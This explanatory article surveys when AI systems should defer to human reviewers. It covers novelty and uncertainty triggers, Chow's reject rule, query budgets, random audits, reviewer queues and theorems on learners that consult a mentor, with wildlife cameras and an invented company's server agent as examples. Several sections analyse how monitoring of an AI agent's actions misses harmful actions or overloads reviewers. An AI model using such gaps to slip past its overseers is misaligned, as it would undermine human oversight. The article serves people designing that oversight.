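# Asking a Human Only About Unfamiliar Inputs: Novelty Detection, Reviewer Fatigue and the Cost of Queries

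## What it means to ask a human only about unfamiliar cases

Some AI systems act alone on familiar inputs and consult a person only when an input looks unlike their training data. For example, a wildlife classifier labels a zebra without help but sends a picture of an unfamiliar animal to an ecologist. A robot arm hands control to an operator when it reaches a position that no human demonstration covered. This approach is attractive because nobody can check every output of a system that handles hundreds of thousands of cases, but a few people may be able to check the unfamiliar ones. How much safer it makes the system depends on whether a program can distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and on how often the system's errors occur on unfamiliar inputs.

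### One photograph from Gorongosa

From 2016 to 2019, ecologists collected pictures from 60 motion-activated cameras in Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique. Such cameras produce more pictures than people can label. In *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimated that one trained expert would need about 200 full days to label a million images. They therefore trained a neural network to label most of the pictures and leave the doubtful ones to people.

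Conservationists had reintroduced African wild dogs to the park, but the network's training pictures contained none, and "wild dog" is not among its 41 categories. Given a photograph of one, the network computes a raw score for each category. A formula condenses the 41 scores into a single number, the energy, which is used as a measure of confidence, and the program compares it with a threshold the researchers fixed in advance. If the energy is on the confident side of the threshold, the program files the picture under the highest-scoring category and nobody looks at it. Otherwise, the picture goes to an expert, who types in the right name. The researchers add that answer to the training set and retrain the network, so that a later version can label wild dogs unaided. Pictures that the program accepted go into the same training set under the program's own labels, so a mistake that gets past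 the threshold can also affect the next version.

In the standard vocabulary, the request to the expert is a *query*, the expert who answers it is the *reviewer*, and handing over the decision is *deferral*. The *trigger* is the rule that selects which cases become queries, here the energy score and its threshold. The *query rate* is the share of all cases that become queries, and *coverage* is the remaining share, which the system decides alone. When Miao and colleagues ran the network on 623,333 new pictures, coverage was 78.7% and the query rate was 21.3%, or about 133,000 pictures. At the expert's pace of 5,000 a day, reviewing those would take about 27 days instead of the 125 needed for all the pictures. The *query budget* is the number of queries that people have time to answer. An ecologist with ten free days can answer 50,000, or 8% of all the pictures, and would have to move the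 threshold so that the network decided the other 83,000 doubtful pictures alone.

The new pictures included 24 of wild dogs and 5 of leopards, which had returned to the park on their own. The trigger caught 20 of the wild dog pictures and 4 of the leopard pictures. The other five were *missed cases*, pictures that needed a human but did not lead to a query. This was a small test, and the result was a little worse in a larger one in the same paper. Miao and colleagues had tuned the network's sensitivity with pictures from 14 rare categories, and it then flagged 90.1% of the validation pictures from those categories. It flagged 75.7% of pictures from 15 categories that were not used in the tuning, which is a fairer guide to how it would handle an animal that nobody anticipated.

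A newer camera system, *Scout* (Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan, 2026), replaces the human in this loop with a large cloud model, GPT-5. *Scout* gives the small model on the camera a second output, a score for whether the animal lies outside the set of species that the model currently covers. If the score is 0.5 or more, the camera uploads the frame to the cloud model. If the cloud model identifies a new species, the system builds training pictures of it and retrains the camera's model, which in one example recognised the same species unaided six hours later. If the camera fails to flag a new species, it records the wrong species, and the right one never enters the training data. The cloud model is also often wrong, with an accuracy of only 56.5 to 65.1% on species outside the initial set when every frame was sent to it.

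### Three reasons for asking

The oldest reason to ask a human is to avoid an immediate error. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read worn or noisy print, and looked for the scheme with the fewest errors at a given rate of rejected characters. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best possible rule, which rejects a character when the probability of the most likely answer falls below a threshold, and derived a general relation between the error and rejection rates. This work grew into a field called *selective prediction*, or machine learning with a reject option. The trigger is still much the same. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, describes models that abstain when their confidence is low. In the basic version, the system doesn't learn from the human's answer,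 so after a clerk reads a rejected character, the same smudge produces the same query the next day.

In *active learning*, a program asks about an example because the answer will help it with later cases. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a common design in which the program keeps a set of hypotheses that all fit the labelled data, and requests labels for examples that will rule some of them out. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky analysed learners of this kind in 1992. The program can pick the example from a pool of unlabelled pictures or even generate it, so it need not be a case that anyone wants decided.

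The query rate does not always fall as humans answer more queries. In the single update that Miao and colleagues tested at Gorongosa, the share of validation pictures the network left to humans rose from 20.5% before retraining to about 28% afterwards, though the retrained network had to tell apart 41 categories instead of 26.

The third tradition, *learning to defer*, takes the reviewer's accuracy into account. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected that selective prediction applies the same fixed penalty to every deferral, even though reviewers such as judges and doctors are better at some cases than at others. They therefore trained the deferral rule on the reviewer's errors as well as the model's. They also proved that learning to defer reduces to selective prediction when the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case.

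### Four triggers that are easy to confuse

A system can hand a case to a human because the input is new, the model's prediction is uncertain, the action is risky, or the human is better at the task. A single score often has to represent several of these conditions, even though they apply to different cases.

The wild dog is an example of a new input. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) trace such inputs to broken sensors, gradual drift in the data, deliberate attempts to mislead the model, and situations missing from the training set. A program can judge whether an input is new by comparing it with the training data, without using the model's prediction.

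A model can also be unsure about a familiar input. The Gorongosa network, for example, sent back a picture of a familiar animal, an antelope, that was half hidden in the dark. Hendrickx and colleagues call this ambiguity and say it occurs where two categories overlap in the measured features or where the model is too simple for the true pattern. More training data fixes neither problem. A trigger for such cases can need very little computation. In *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images* (2017), a simple confidence threshold of 43% let a network label 97.2% of the pictures that contained animals with 96.6% accuracy, matching human volunteers.

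Risk is also distinct from unfamiliarity, because an action can be dangerous in a situation the system has met many times. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot moving an eating utensil close to a person's mouth. The position may be familiar, but it leaves little room for error, whereas a gripper moving through empty space can deviate quite far without harm.

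The algorithm keeps two scores. For novelty, it trains several copies of the control policy on different samples of the human demonstrations and measures how much the copies disagree about the next movement. For risk, it estimates the chance that the robot will fail to complete the task from its present position. The robot calls the operator when either score exceeds its threshold, and the operator's actions are added to the training data. The operator sets a query budget as a share of time steps, and the program sets each threshold so that the scores at this share of past positions would have exceeded it. Because either score is enough, the robot could call the operator up to twice as often as the budget allows. The risk score ignores how bad a failure would be, so a spilled spoonful counts the same as an injured mouth.

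Madras and colleagues illustrate the last condition with skin cancer. Suppose a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, so a rule based on its confidence would pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its low confidence. In a similar case at Gorongosa, volunteers had labelled a picture "warthog" and the network labelled it "vervet monkey". Experts looked again and found no warthog, only a monkey in the lower left corner.

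The difference between the conditions is clearest in edge cases. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has trained only on daylight photographs and now receives infrared pictures taken at night. These inputs are new but should not be rejected, because the animals are the same and a good classifier can name them, even though the pictures look nothing like the training data. A trigger based on appearance would send a reviewer every picture taken after sunset.

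The opposite case, a familiar animal with the wrong label, was far more common at Gorongosa than the few missed wild dogs suggest. Two experts checked 1,000 of the labels that the system had accepted on its own and found 88.6% correct. If that sample is representative, about 56,000 of the roughly 490,000 accepted pictures are mislabelled. Five of those show wild dogs or leopards. The 14 rare categories left out of training may account for some more, but most of the rest presumably show ordinary animals, often obscured, which the network misidentified with high confidence. A perfect detector of new species would have removed almost none of these errors. It would still have been useful to an ecologist waiting for the first leopard, because missing that leopard can matter more than mislabelling a thousand baboons.

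### The risk-coverage curve

Researchers in selective prediction describe a system by how its error rate changes as it hands over more cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, give the usual definitions. Let f(x) be the model's answer to an input x and y the correct answer. Let g(x) equal 1 if the system decides x alone and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is then the average value of g:

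φ = E[g(x)]

*Selective risk* is the average loss on the cases that the system decides alone:

R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ

Here ℓ is the loss on a single case. If ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the selective risk is the error rate among the cases that no human sees. At Gorongosa, this rate was about 11.4% at a coverage of 78.7%.

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured one on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories with 10,000 test pictures. At full coverage their network got 6.79% of the pictures wrong. At 90% coverage the error rate on the remaining pictures was 2.43%, and at 70% it was 0.32%. That leaves 679 unreviewed errors with no queries, about 219 with 1,000 queries and about 22 with 3,000. The curve is steep near full coverage and flattens as coverage falls, so early queries catch more errors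 on average than later ones.

The flattening also changes the reviewer's job, because later queries have lower *trigger precision*, the share of queries that concern a case where the system would have erred or done harm. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tested an ordinary network with a plain threshold on its confidence. Their figures imply that about 420 of its first 1,000 queries caught an error, but only about 230 of the next 2,000 did. A reviewer working through those 2,000 pictures would find the machine right on nearly nine out of ten.

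Selective risk leaves out the reviewer's mistakes, so a low figure does not guarantee that the whole system rarely errs. The CIFAR-10 curve also comes from test pictures of the same kind as the training pictures, so it shows what an uncertainty trigger can do on familiar kinds of input but gives no assurance about others. Even when the kind of input stays the same, the query rate can differ from the plan. When Geifman and El-Yaniv set the ordinary network's threshold on its training pictures and aimed for 75% coverage, they got 64% on the test pictures, so the query rate was 36% instead of 25%. To correct this, they set the threshold on a separate batch of pictures, which need no labels.

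### Inductive ambiguity in AI safety

In AI safety, this idea is called *inductive ambiguity identification*. It is the first of eight problems in the 2016 agenda by Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. They asked how to train systems to notify people of cases whose classification is "highly under-determined from the training data", while "querying the user only when necessary". They took the name from a 2014 agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, and noted that Amodei and colleagues had described nearly the same problem in 2016 under the name robustness to distributional change.

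Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with an old parable about an army network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and the network had learned to measure brightness. The triggers above could easily miss a sunny picture of an American tank, because bright pictures and American tanks are both familiar and the network may be quite confident. The case needs a human because two rules, one about tanks and one about brightness, fit the training data equally well but classify this picture differently. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would recognise this gap in its data and request clarification. They also wanted guarantees that after a certain period the system would make no significant mistakes at all, which is a much stricter standard than a low selective risk.

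MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the agenda, gives the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty in a house with a cat. A robot built to identify ambiguity would pause and ask its operator whether cats are food. Under the agenda's alternative, called conservative concepts, the robot would assume in doubtful cases that things are not food, without using any human time. MIRI judged that ambiguity identification was "probably too mild a restriction on its own" for a system that otherwise pursues its goals with little supervision.

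## When a question is worth its cost

A system that asks people questions, unlike a robot with conservative concepts, needs a rule for which questions justify the reviewer's time. The simplest rules come from comparing costs. In an invented example, a company runs an AI agent that takes 10,000 actions a day on its servers, such as deleting files, changing settings and sending messages. Ten of these actions are harmful, and each one that goes through costs $1,000 to repair. A reviewer takes two minutes to check an action, which costs $2 in wages, and can check 240 in an eight-hour day.

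### Chow's rule

Let an error cost 1 and a query cost c, in the same unit. Let p be the probability of the model's most likely answer. If the system acts alone, it errs with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is also 1 − p. If it asks a reviewer who never errs, the cost is c. Asking is therefore cheaper when

1 − p > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c

Chow described this threshold rule in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the model answers alone if p is above 0.8. It does so whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, so the program only has to determine whether p is above the threshold.

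For nearly all of the company's actions, the most likely answer is "harmless", so 1 − p is the probability of harm, h. A query costs $2 and an error costs $1,000, so c = 0.002, and a query is worth making if h is above 0.2%. The average action has an h of 0.1%. A query about a randomly chosen action therefore saves $1 on average and costs $2, so the company should ask only if it can pick out the riskier actions.

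Real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer answers wrongly with probability e, a query costs c + e, and the rule becomes

p < 1 − c − e

With c = 0.2 and e = 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The system should decide more cases itself, because asking would replace some of its errors with the reviewer's.

This version works badly for the company, because it charges every mistake at the same rate. A reviewer who is wrong about 5% of actions would raise the price of a query from 0.002 to 0.052, and hardly any action would seem worth asking about. But most of those mistakes would be refusals of harmless actions, which cost a few dollars of delay instead of $1,000. It makes more sense to separate the two kinds of mistake. Let m be the probability that the reviewer approves an action that is in fact harmful. A query then prevents harm with probability h(1 − m), and it is worth asking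 when

h > c / (1 − m)

If the reviewer misses one harmful action in ten, the threshold rises only from 0.20% to 0.22%, but it rises to 0.40% if the reviewer misses half. Needless refusals add directly to c, the cost of a query. A reviewer who refuses 5% of harmless actions, at $20 per refusal, adds about $1 per query.

### A budget sets its own price

Many organisations can't say what a query costs them, but they do know how many hours their reviewers work. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the same kind of rule is optimal in either case: defer the cases whose expected loss is above a threshold. They compared three ways to state the problem: minimise total cost at a fixed cost per query, maximise coverage while keeping selective risk under a target, or minimise selective risk while keeping coverage above a target. These differ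 only in how the threshold is set. If several cases fall exactly on the threshold, the system may have to choose among them at random to hit the target.

If each query has a fixed cost, the threshold for expected loss equals that cost. If the reviewer's time is limited instead, the system in effect ranks the cases by expected loss and sends the highest ones first until the time runs out. The expected loss of the last case that fits becomes the threshold and acts as the cost of a query.

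Suppose the company ranks its actions by h, and the 240th has an h of 0.5%. The last query of the day then prevents $5 of expected harm for $2 of wages. The company is turning away other queries worth nearly $5 each, so it should hire another reviewer. If the 240th action has an h of only 0.1%, the last few queries cost more than they save, and the reviewer should stop earlier. The same comparison applies to Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 curve, where the 2,000 queries after the first 1,000 prevented about 197 errors. On average, those queries were worth making only if each cost less than a tenth as much as an error.

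The ranking should also reflect what the reviewer can do about a case. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking cases by the chance that an answer is wrong, whether review could fix it, its impact and the cost of the review. On the paper's benchmark, with a budget of 20%, this ranking and a ranking by risk alone left nearly the same exposure to wrong answers. It did better on a second measure, but that advantage depended on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) ranks cases by whether the human's answer is likely to change the action. In a setting where most cases clearly called for the same action, picking the cases closest to the decision boundary already worked well, because the cases a human could change were there. This ranking therefore matters most when a reviewer knows things that could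 overturn a decision the model rates as safe.

### What an answer is worth later

Chow's rule counts only the case at hand. If the answer also improves later decisions, let V be the expected saving on those. The system should then ask when

(1 − p) + V > c + e

V can be much larger than the other terms. Suppose the company's agent starts to use a new backup tool, and there is a 0.1% chance that its cleanup command deletes backups the company needs, doing $1,000 of damage with every use. Asking about a single use saves $1 on average, which is less than the query costs. But if the agent will issue the command 500 times, the expected harm is $500, and one answer can prevent nearly all of it. V would be zero if the 500 uses were unrelated, because the reviewer's answer about one wouldn't help the agent judge the next.

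The value of a label depends on why the model is uncertain. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) split the expected loss into a part caused by randomness in the outcome and a part caused by too little training data. More labels can reduce only the second part, which Chow's rule leaves out because it assumes that the probabilities are known exactly. Franc and Paplham instead propose deferring when the expected *regret* exceeds the query cost. Regret is the gap between the model's loss and that of the best possible predictor with full knowledge of the data's distribution.

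They illustrate this with a straight line fitted to ten noisy points. In the middle of the training data, noise alone gives an expected squared error of 2.66. With a penalty of 2 for abstaining, a rule that counts all the uncertainty makes the model abstain there, although more data would barely help. Under the regret rule, the model answers in the middle and abstains far from the training points, which is closer to what a novelty trigger is meant to do.

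Regret is an incomplete rule for deciding when to consult people, though, because the best possible predictor in Franc and Paplham's definition uses the same inputs as the model. The rule would never send a reviewer a case that can't be predicted better than chance from those inputs, even if the reviewer could settle it by opening the file or calling its owner.

### Ten harmful actions in ten thousand

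Suppose the company now installs a trigger that flags 8 of the 10 harmful actions and 2% of the 9,990 harmless ones. That makes 8 + 200 = 208 queries a day. Trigger precision is 8/208, or about 3.8%, so the reviewer sees 25 harmless actions for every harmful one.

The precision is low because harmless actions are so common. If a share b of all actions is harmful, and the trigger flags a share s of the harmful actions and a share f of the harmless ones, then

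precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Here b = 0.001, s = 0.8 and f = 0.02. Catching all ten harmful actions would raise precision only to 4.8%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 7.4%.

The queries can be worthwhile despite their low precision, because the average flagged action carries $38 of expected harm, 19 times the price of a query. How they compare with other policies depends on how many harmful actions the reviewer recognises. The catch rates in this table are assumed, though experiments with people have measured some real ones.

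| Policy | Queries a day | Reviewer's catch rate | Harmful actions stopped | Daily cost of queries and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | none | 0 | $10,000 |
| Ask when the trigger fires | 208 | 90% | 7.2 | $3,216 |
| Ask when the trigger fires | 208 | 50% | 4.0 | $6,416 |
| Ask about everything | 10,000 | 90% | 9.0 | $21,000 |
| Ask about everything | 10,000 | 50% | 5.0 | $25,000 |

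Asking about everything would take 42 reviewers. If they were as careful as the single reviewer, they would stop 1.8 more harmful actions a day, at a cost of about $10,900 for each additional action stopped. That is worth paying if a harmful action costs $100,000, but not if it costs $1,000. If their catch rate fell below 72% because nearly everything they saw was harmless, they would stop fewer harmful actions than one attentive reviewer with the trigger.

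Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found a case where asking about almost every action had the lowest calculated cost. Turan labelled 125 actions of a coding agent by hand and judged that 31 of them should be blocked. Letting one of those through cost 50, and asking about a safe action cost 1. The company's cost ratio is even higher, at 500 to 1, yet it shouldn't ask about everything, because only one in a thousand of its actions is harmful. About a quarter of Turan's actions deserved blocking because Turan had deliberately chosen hard cases. Turan's result therefore depends on the mix of actions as well as the chosen costs, and a coding agent's ordinary work would probably include far more routine actions.

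### Errors that no trigger flags

The company's review log covers only 208 actions, so the company can't use it to discover the two harmful ones among the other 9,792. If the reviewer checked unflagged actions at random, they would find one harmful action per 4,900 checks or so, on average.

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, describe the same difficulty in a real task. A firm wanted to keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech, which made up less than 0.1% of all pages. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of each kind of page, someone would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page it had labeled harmless. The usual remedy is to inspect the pages the classifier is least sure about. Attenberg et al. point out that this mostly finds near misses and skips the cases where the classifier is confident and wrong.

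Attenberg and colleagues paid people on a crowdsourcing site to find pages that would fool the classifier, with a bonus of up to 50 cents that grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. For hate speech, the classifier got 27% of the submitted pages wrong, compared with 9% of pages in a sample spread evenly over the confidence scores. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had called the page harmless with 100% confidence. The classifier therefore made many confident errors, and a trigger based on confidence would have sent none of the most confident ones to a reviewer. The rates don't estimate how common such errors are, because the workers went looking for them.

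A program can do part of this search. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and non-black cats. It learned to go by colour, so it confidently labelled white dogs as cats. Their method takes the pictures that the classifier confidently called cats and groups them by visual features and confidence. It asks for the correct label of one picture from each group, then queries more from groups where it finds errors, while still trying groups it has little information about. Its queries soon went mostly to white chihuahuas and brown dogs, with few to white cats.

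With a budget of 20% of those pictures, the method did better than random queries, queries about the least confident predictions and queries about the pictures least similar to the training data. The last comparison matters most for a system that asks only about unfamiliar inputs. A novelty detector could miss a white dog, or the sunny picture of an American tank, because only the combination of features is new. But the method works only if errors cluster in groups that the available features can distinguish. Otherwise, as Lakkaraju and colleagues note, no algorithm could beat a blind search.

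### Random checks and the 3/n bound

Suppose the company checks n unflagged actions at random and finds no harm. If the true share of harmful actions is π, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − π)ⁿ. The highest π that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of (1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which concerns side effects in small medical trials, gives the exact answer:

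π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n above about 30, this is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n clean checks, the company can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below 3/n.

At 20 random checks a day, the company would need 75 working days to collect 1,500. If all were clean, the upper bound on the harm rate would be 0.2%, which is also the break-even rate for a query at $1,000 per harm. The company would then know that asking about all the unflagged actions is not worthwhile. But 0.2% of the 9,792 unflagged actions is almost 20 harmful actions a day, twice as many as the example contains in total. Lowering the bound to the true figure of two a day would take about 14,700 clean checks, or nearly three years.

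The bound also holds only if the reviewer recognises harm on sight. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a study that detected no side effects has not shown that there are none, and advises readers to check how thoroughly the study looked for them. If the reviewer notices only half of the harmful actions, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The twenty random checks cost $40 a day and catch about $4 of harm, but they are still worth running because they are the only queries that measure what the trigger misses. They may also reveal a cause shared by many errors. If the two missed actions each day have the same cause, such as a script that deletes files with misleading names, the checks would find an example after about 245 days, at a cost of $9,800. Fixing the cause would save $2,000 a day and recover that money in five days. If each missed action had a different cause, finding one would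 save very little.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, build random checks into the trigger. Their simplest algorithm sends every decision with a confidence score below a threshold to an expert, and it also sends each of the others with a small probability γ. If the expert finds an error in a spot check, the threshold rises sharply, because that error stands for roughly 1/γ errors of which most went unseen. Each error among the flagged decisions lowers the threshold slightly. Over time, the share of errors that escape the expert approaches a target α, however poor the confidence scores are. After n errors, the distance from the target is at most

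(1/η + 1/γ) / n

where η sets how far the threshold moves at each step.

The number n counts errors, so the guarantee is weak when errors are rare. The company's 20 random checks a day correspond to a γ of about 0.2%. Even without the 1/η term, it would take some 9,800 harmful actions, or 980 days, to guarantee that the share missed is within five percentage points of the target. Gibbs and colleagues tested their algorithms on data in which errors were much more common. In one test, GPT-5.4 judged whether other models had complied with unsafe requests, and 30% of the responses were unsafe. The share of errors missed stayed close to the target in that test. On a second set, with 21% unsafe responses and some prompts designed to fool automated judges, it was slightly above the target for two of the three algorithms. For rare errors, Gibbs and colleagues offer a looser guarantee on missed errors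 as a share of all decisions. All of these results assume that the expert is always right.

### Waiting for the reviewer

A query also costs time, and the delay grows quickly as the reviewer gets busier. In the simplest queueing model, queries arrive independently at a steady average rate, one reviewer answers them in turn, and the time per answer varies randomly around its mean. Let ρ be the load, which is the share of the reviewer's time that the queries take up. The mean wait before the reviewer starts on a query, measured in average answering times, is

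ρ / (1 − ρ)

The mean wait is 4 times as long as it takes to answer a query at 80% load, and 19 times as long at 95%. The company's 208 queries take up 87% of its reviewer's day, so an action waits about 13 minutes. If the 20 random checks join the same queue, the load reaches 95% and the mean wait 38 minutes. The reviewer can avoid most of this by checking the random sample in idle moments, since those actions have already gone ahead. That would not help if the trigger flagged 2.4% of harmless actions instead of 2%, because there would be about 248 queries a day for a reviewer who can answer 240, and the backlog would grow every day.

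*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, requires designers to set the trigger for human review and the number of reviewers together. It also compares the expected wait for a reviewer with the time in which an action can still be undone. If the wait is longer, the human's answer comes too late to matter, and the framework denies the action by default. This prevents harm, but it also blocks harmless work whenever the reviewers are busy.

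When several agents share a reviewer, a query from one delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that can either search for missing information or ask a person for it. A successful search leaves the person free for another agent, so each agent's best choice depends on what the others need. An agent with more work it can do without the information may do better to ask sooner, presumably because it can keep working while it waits. In this setting, the query cost c rises when other agents are waiting instead of staying fixed.

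The simple formula also assumes that queries arrive independently, but unfamiliar events often occur together. A software update can change a thousand files at once, and a power outage in San Francisco left many robotaxis needing help at the same time. Suppose an update at the company makes 300 harmless actions look new within a few minutes. The reviewer can answer 30 queries an hour, but 26 an hour are already arriving, which leaves time for only four an hour from the backlog. Clearing it takes 75 working hours, or more than nine working days. Spread over a month, the 300 extra queries would raise the average load only from 87% to about 92%, so a manager who planned from monthly averages would see little cause for concern.

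Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, analysed this problem for centres that give remote help to driverless cars. In the design they studied, a car that expects trouble sends simulations of several possible futures to many operators at once, so each request arrives as a batch of tasks. They found that this batching strongly affects how many operators a centre needs. In ordinary queues, larger centres have relatively steadier workloads because independent requests average out. They proved that when batches grow in proportion to the number of operators, the relative swings in workload persist however large the centre becomes. Even so, they calculated that remote help would need far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car.

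A centre that can't staff for the worst surge needs a plan for when one comes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load per reviewer, above which the system must slow down, pause its low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Raising the trigger's threshold would also shorten the queue, but the system would then act alone on more unfamiliar cases just when something unusual is happening.

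### What the cost models assume

The models above require someone to state the costs in advance. The company's $1,000 is an average, and a single deleted customer database could cost more than a year of ordinary harm. People may also disagree about what counts as harmful. Turan had a language model play three different reviewers and label the 125 actions as each. The "cautious" reviewer called 45 safe and the "pragmatic" one 87. If real reviewers differ as much, the best threshold depends on whose judgement sets the costs.

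Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only when these are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. Accuracy is even harder to check for rare harms. If actions scored at 0.2% really are harmful 0.2% of the time, the company would have to label 5,000 of them to find about ten harmful ones. A fixed budget requires only that cases be ranked correctly, and Franc and colleagues show that any score that ranks them by expected loss is enough. But confident errors make the ranking wrong too, and they may be especially likely on new inputs. Hendrickx and colleagues note that most classifiers that learn only the boundaries between categories have no information about how far an input is from the training data, so their confidence may not fall when the input is unfamiliar.

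The last assumption is that m, the reviewer's miss rate, stays constant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests measuring it by slipping known bad actions into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. In the example, a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 50% would let three more harmful actions through each day, and the only sign in the log would be a few more approvals among 208. If the catch rate falls because there are more queries, as in Turan's simulation, each additional query also makes the others less valuable, so the right cost to assign to a query depends on how many the system has already asked.

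## What theorems say about asking less over time

The cost models treat every day alike, but a system that learns from its reviewer's answers should need fewer of them over time. Several theorems show that its query rate can fall to zero without making it unsafe, if it has a reliable human to consult, a good measure of how similar two inputs are, and a known set of rules that includes the human's own. But the decline can be very slow. For inputs with ten dimensions, the main algorithms would still send a human more than half of the first million cases.

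### Learners that know what they know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that must either answer each input accurately or reply "I don't know". When it replies "I don't know", it then sees the correct answer. A run fails if the learner gives even one wrong answer, and the probability of failure must stay below a fixed limit. The number of "I don't know" replies must also stay below a fixed limit, however long the run lasts and even if an adversary picks the inputs.

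Their example is a learner that predicts fights for a bar owner. One patron, the instigator, causes a fight whenever he is in the bar unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner doesn't know who they are. Suppose there are three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cal, which allows six combinations of instigator and peacemaker. On the first night Ann and Bob come. Some of the six combinations imply a fight and others don't, so the learner replies "I don't know". A fight breaks out, which leaves two possibilities: Cal is the peacemaker, and either Ann or Bob is the instigator. On the second night all three come. The learner has never seen this group, but both remaining possibilities imply peace, so it predicts peace without asking. On the third night Ann comes alone. There will be a fight if she is the instigator and peace if Bob is, so the learner asks again. The answer identifies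 the instigator, and the learner never needs to ask again.

With ten patrons there are 90 combinations, and each "I don't know" rules out at least one, so the learner needs at most 89 queries to predict the outcome for all 1,024 possible groups. It asks when the rules that still fit the data disagree, rather than when the input is novel. It would also ask about the sunny picture of an American tank.

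A learner that must never be wrong can need a very large number of queries. Suppose an action is safe only if certain conditions all hold, and the learner has to find out which of 40 possible conditions matter. A learner that may make mistakes can treat an action as unsafe whenever it is unsure. It will make at most 41 mistakes, all of them refusals of safe actions. Li and colleagues note that if no mistakes are allowed, the learner can need on the order of 2²⁰ queries, or about a million. Learning also takes more observations when the same action only sometimes does harm. Li and colleagues' bound then requires 738 observations to estimate the action's probability of harm to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

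### Agents that can fall into traps

In the bar, a wrong prediction does not change who comes the next night. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), by contrast, studies agents whose actions can lead into a trap, a state that permanently lowers the reward they can earn. In the simplest case, one action earns a reward of 1 at every step and the other leads to a state that earns 0 forever. An agent that doesn't know which is which can find out only by risking the trap, so no algorithm can do well in both versions of this world.

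Kosoy's agent can therefore delegate a step to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap, and must choose the best action with at least some small probability. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves, and drops those that become too improbable. Anything the advisor might do is safe, so the agent takes an action itself only if the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise delegates.

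For an agent that plans about T steps ahead, the number of delegations grows as T^(1/4) and total regret grows as T^(3/4). Regret is measured against the best possible policy, so the agent can outperform a mediocre advisor. If T is a million, the agent delegates about 32 times and loses about 3% of the achievable reward, before constant factors. These factors grow at least as fast as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so 100 hypotheses multiply both figures by 1,000 or more.

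*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of hypotheses. Its agent takes the most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. To decide whether to ask the mentor for help, the agent draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It asks when the sampled mentor would do better in the sampled world than the agent's own worst case, by a margin that varies at random.

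"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that the probability of a query goes to zero while the agent's performance at least approaches the mentor's. With high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will also never cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers could not have described that event. However, the agent's beliefs are intractable to compute in general. The results on queries and performance also hold only in the limit of infinite time, so an operator can't use them to predict the number of queries in the first year.

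### The chance of avoiding every catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) is the theoretical work closest to asking only about unfamiliar inputs. It uses a measure of distance between inputs in place of beliefs about the world. At each step t, the agent sees an input xₜ and either takes an action yₜ or queries a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability that the step causes no catastrophe (irreparable harm), given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe is the product of its payoffs.

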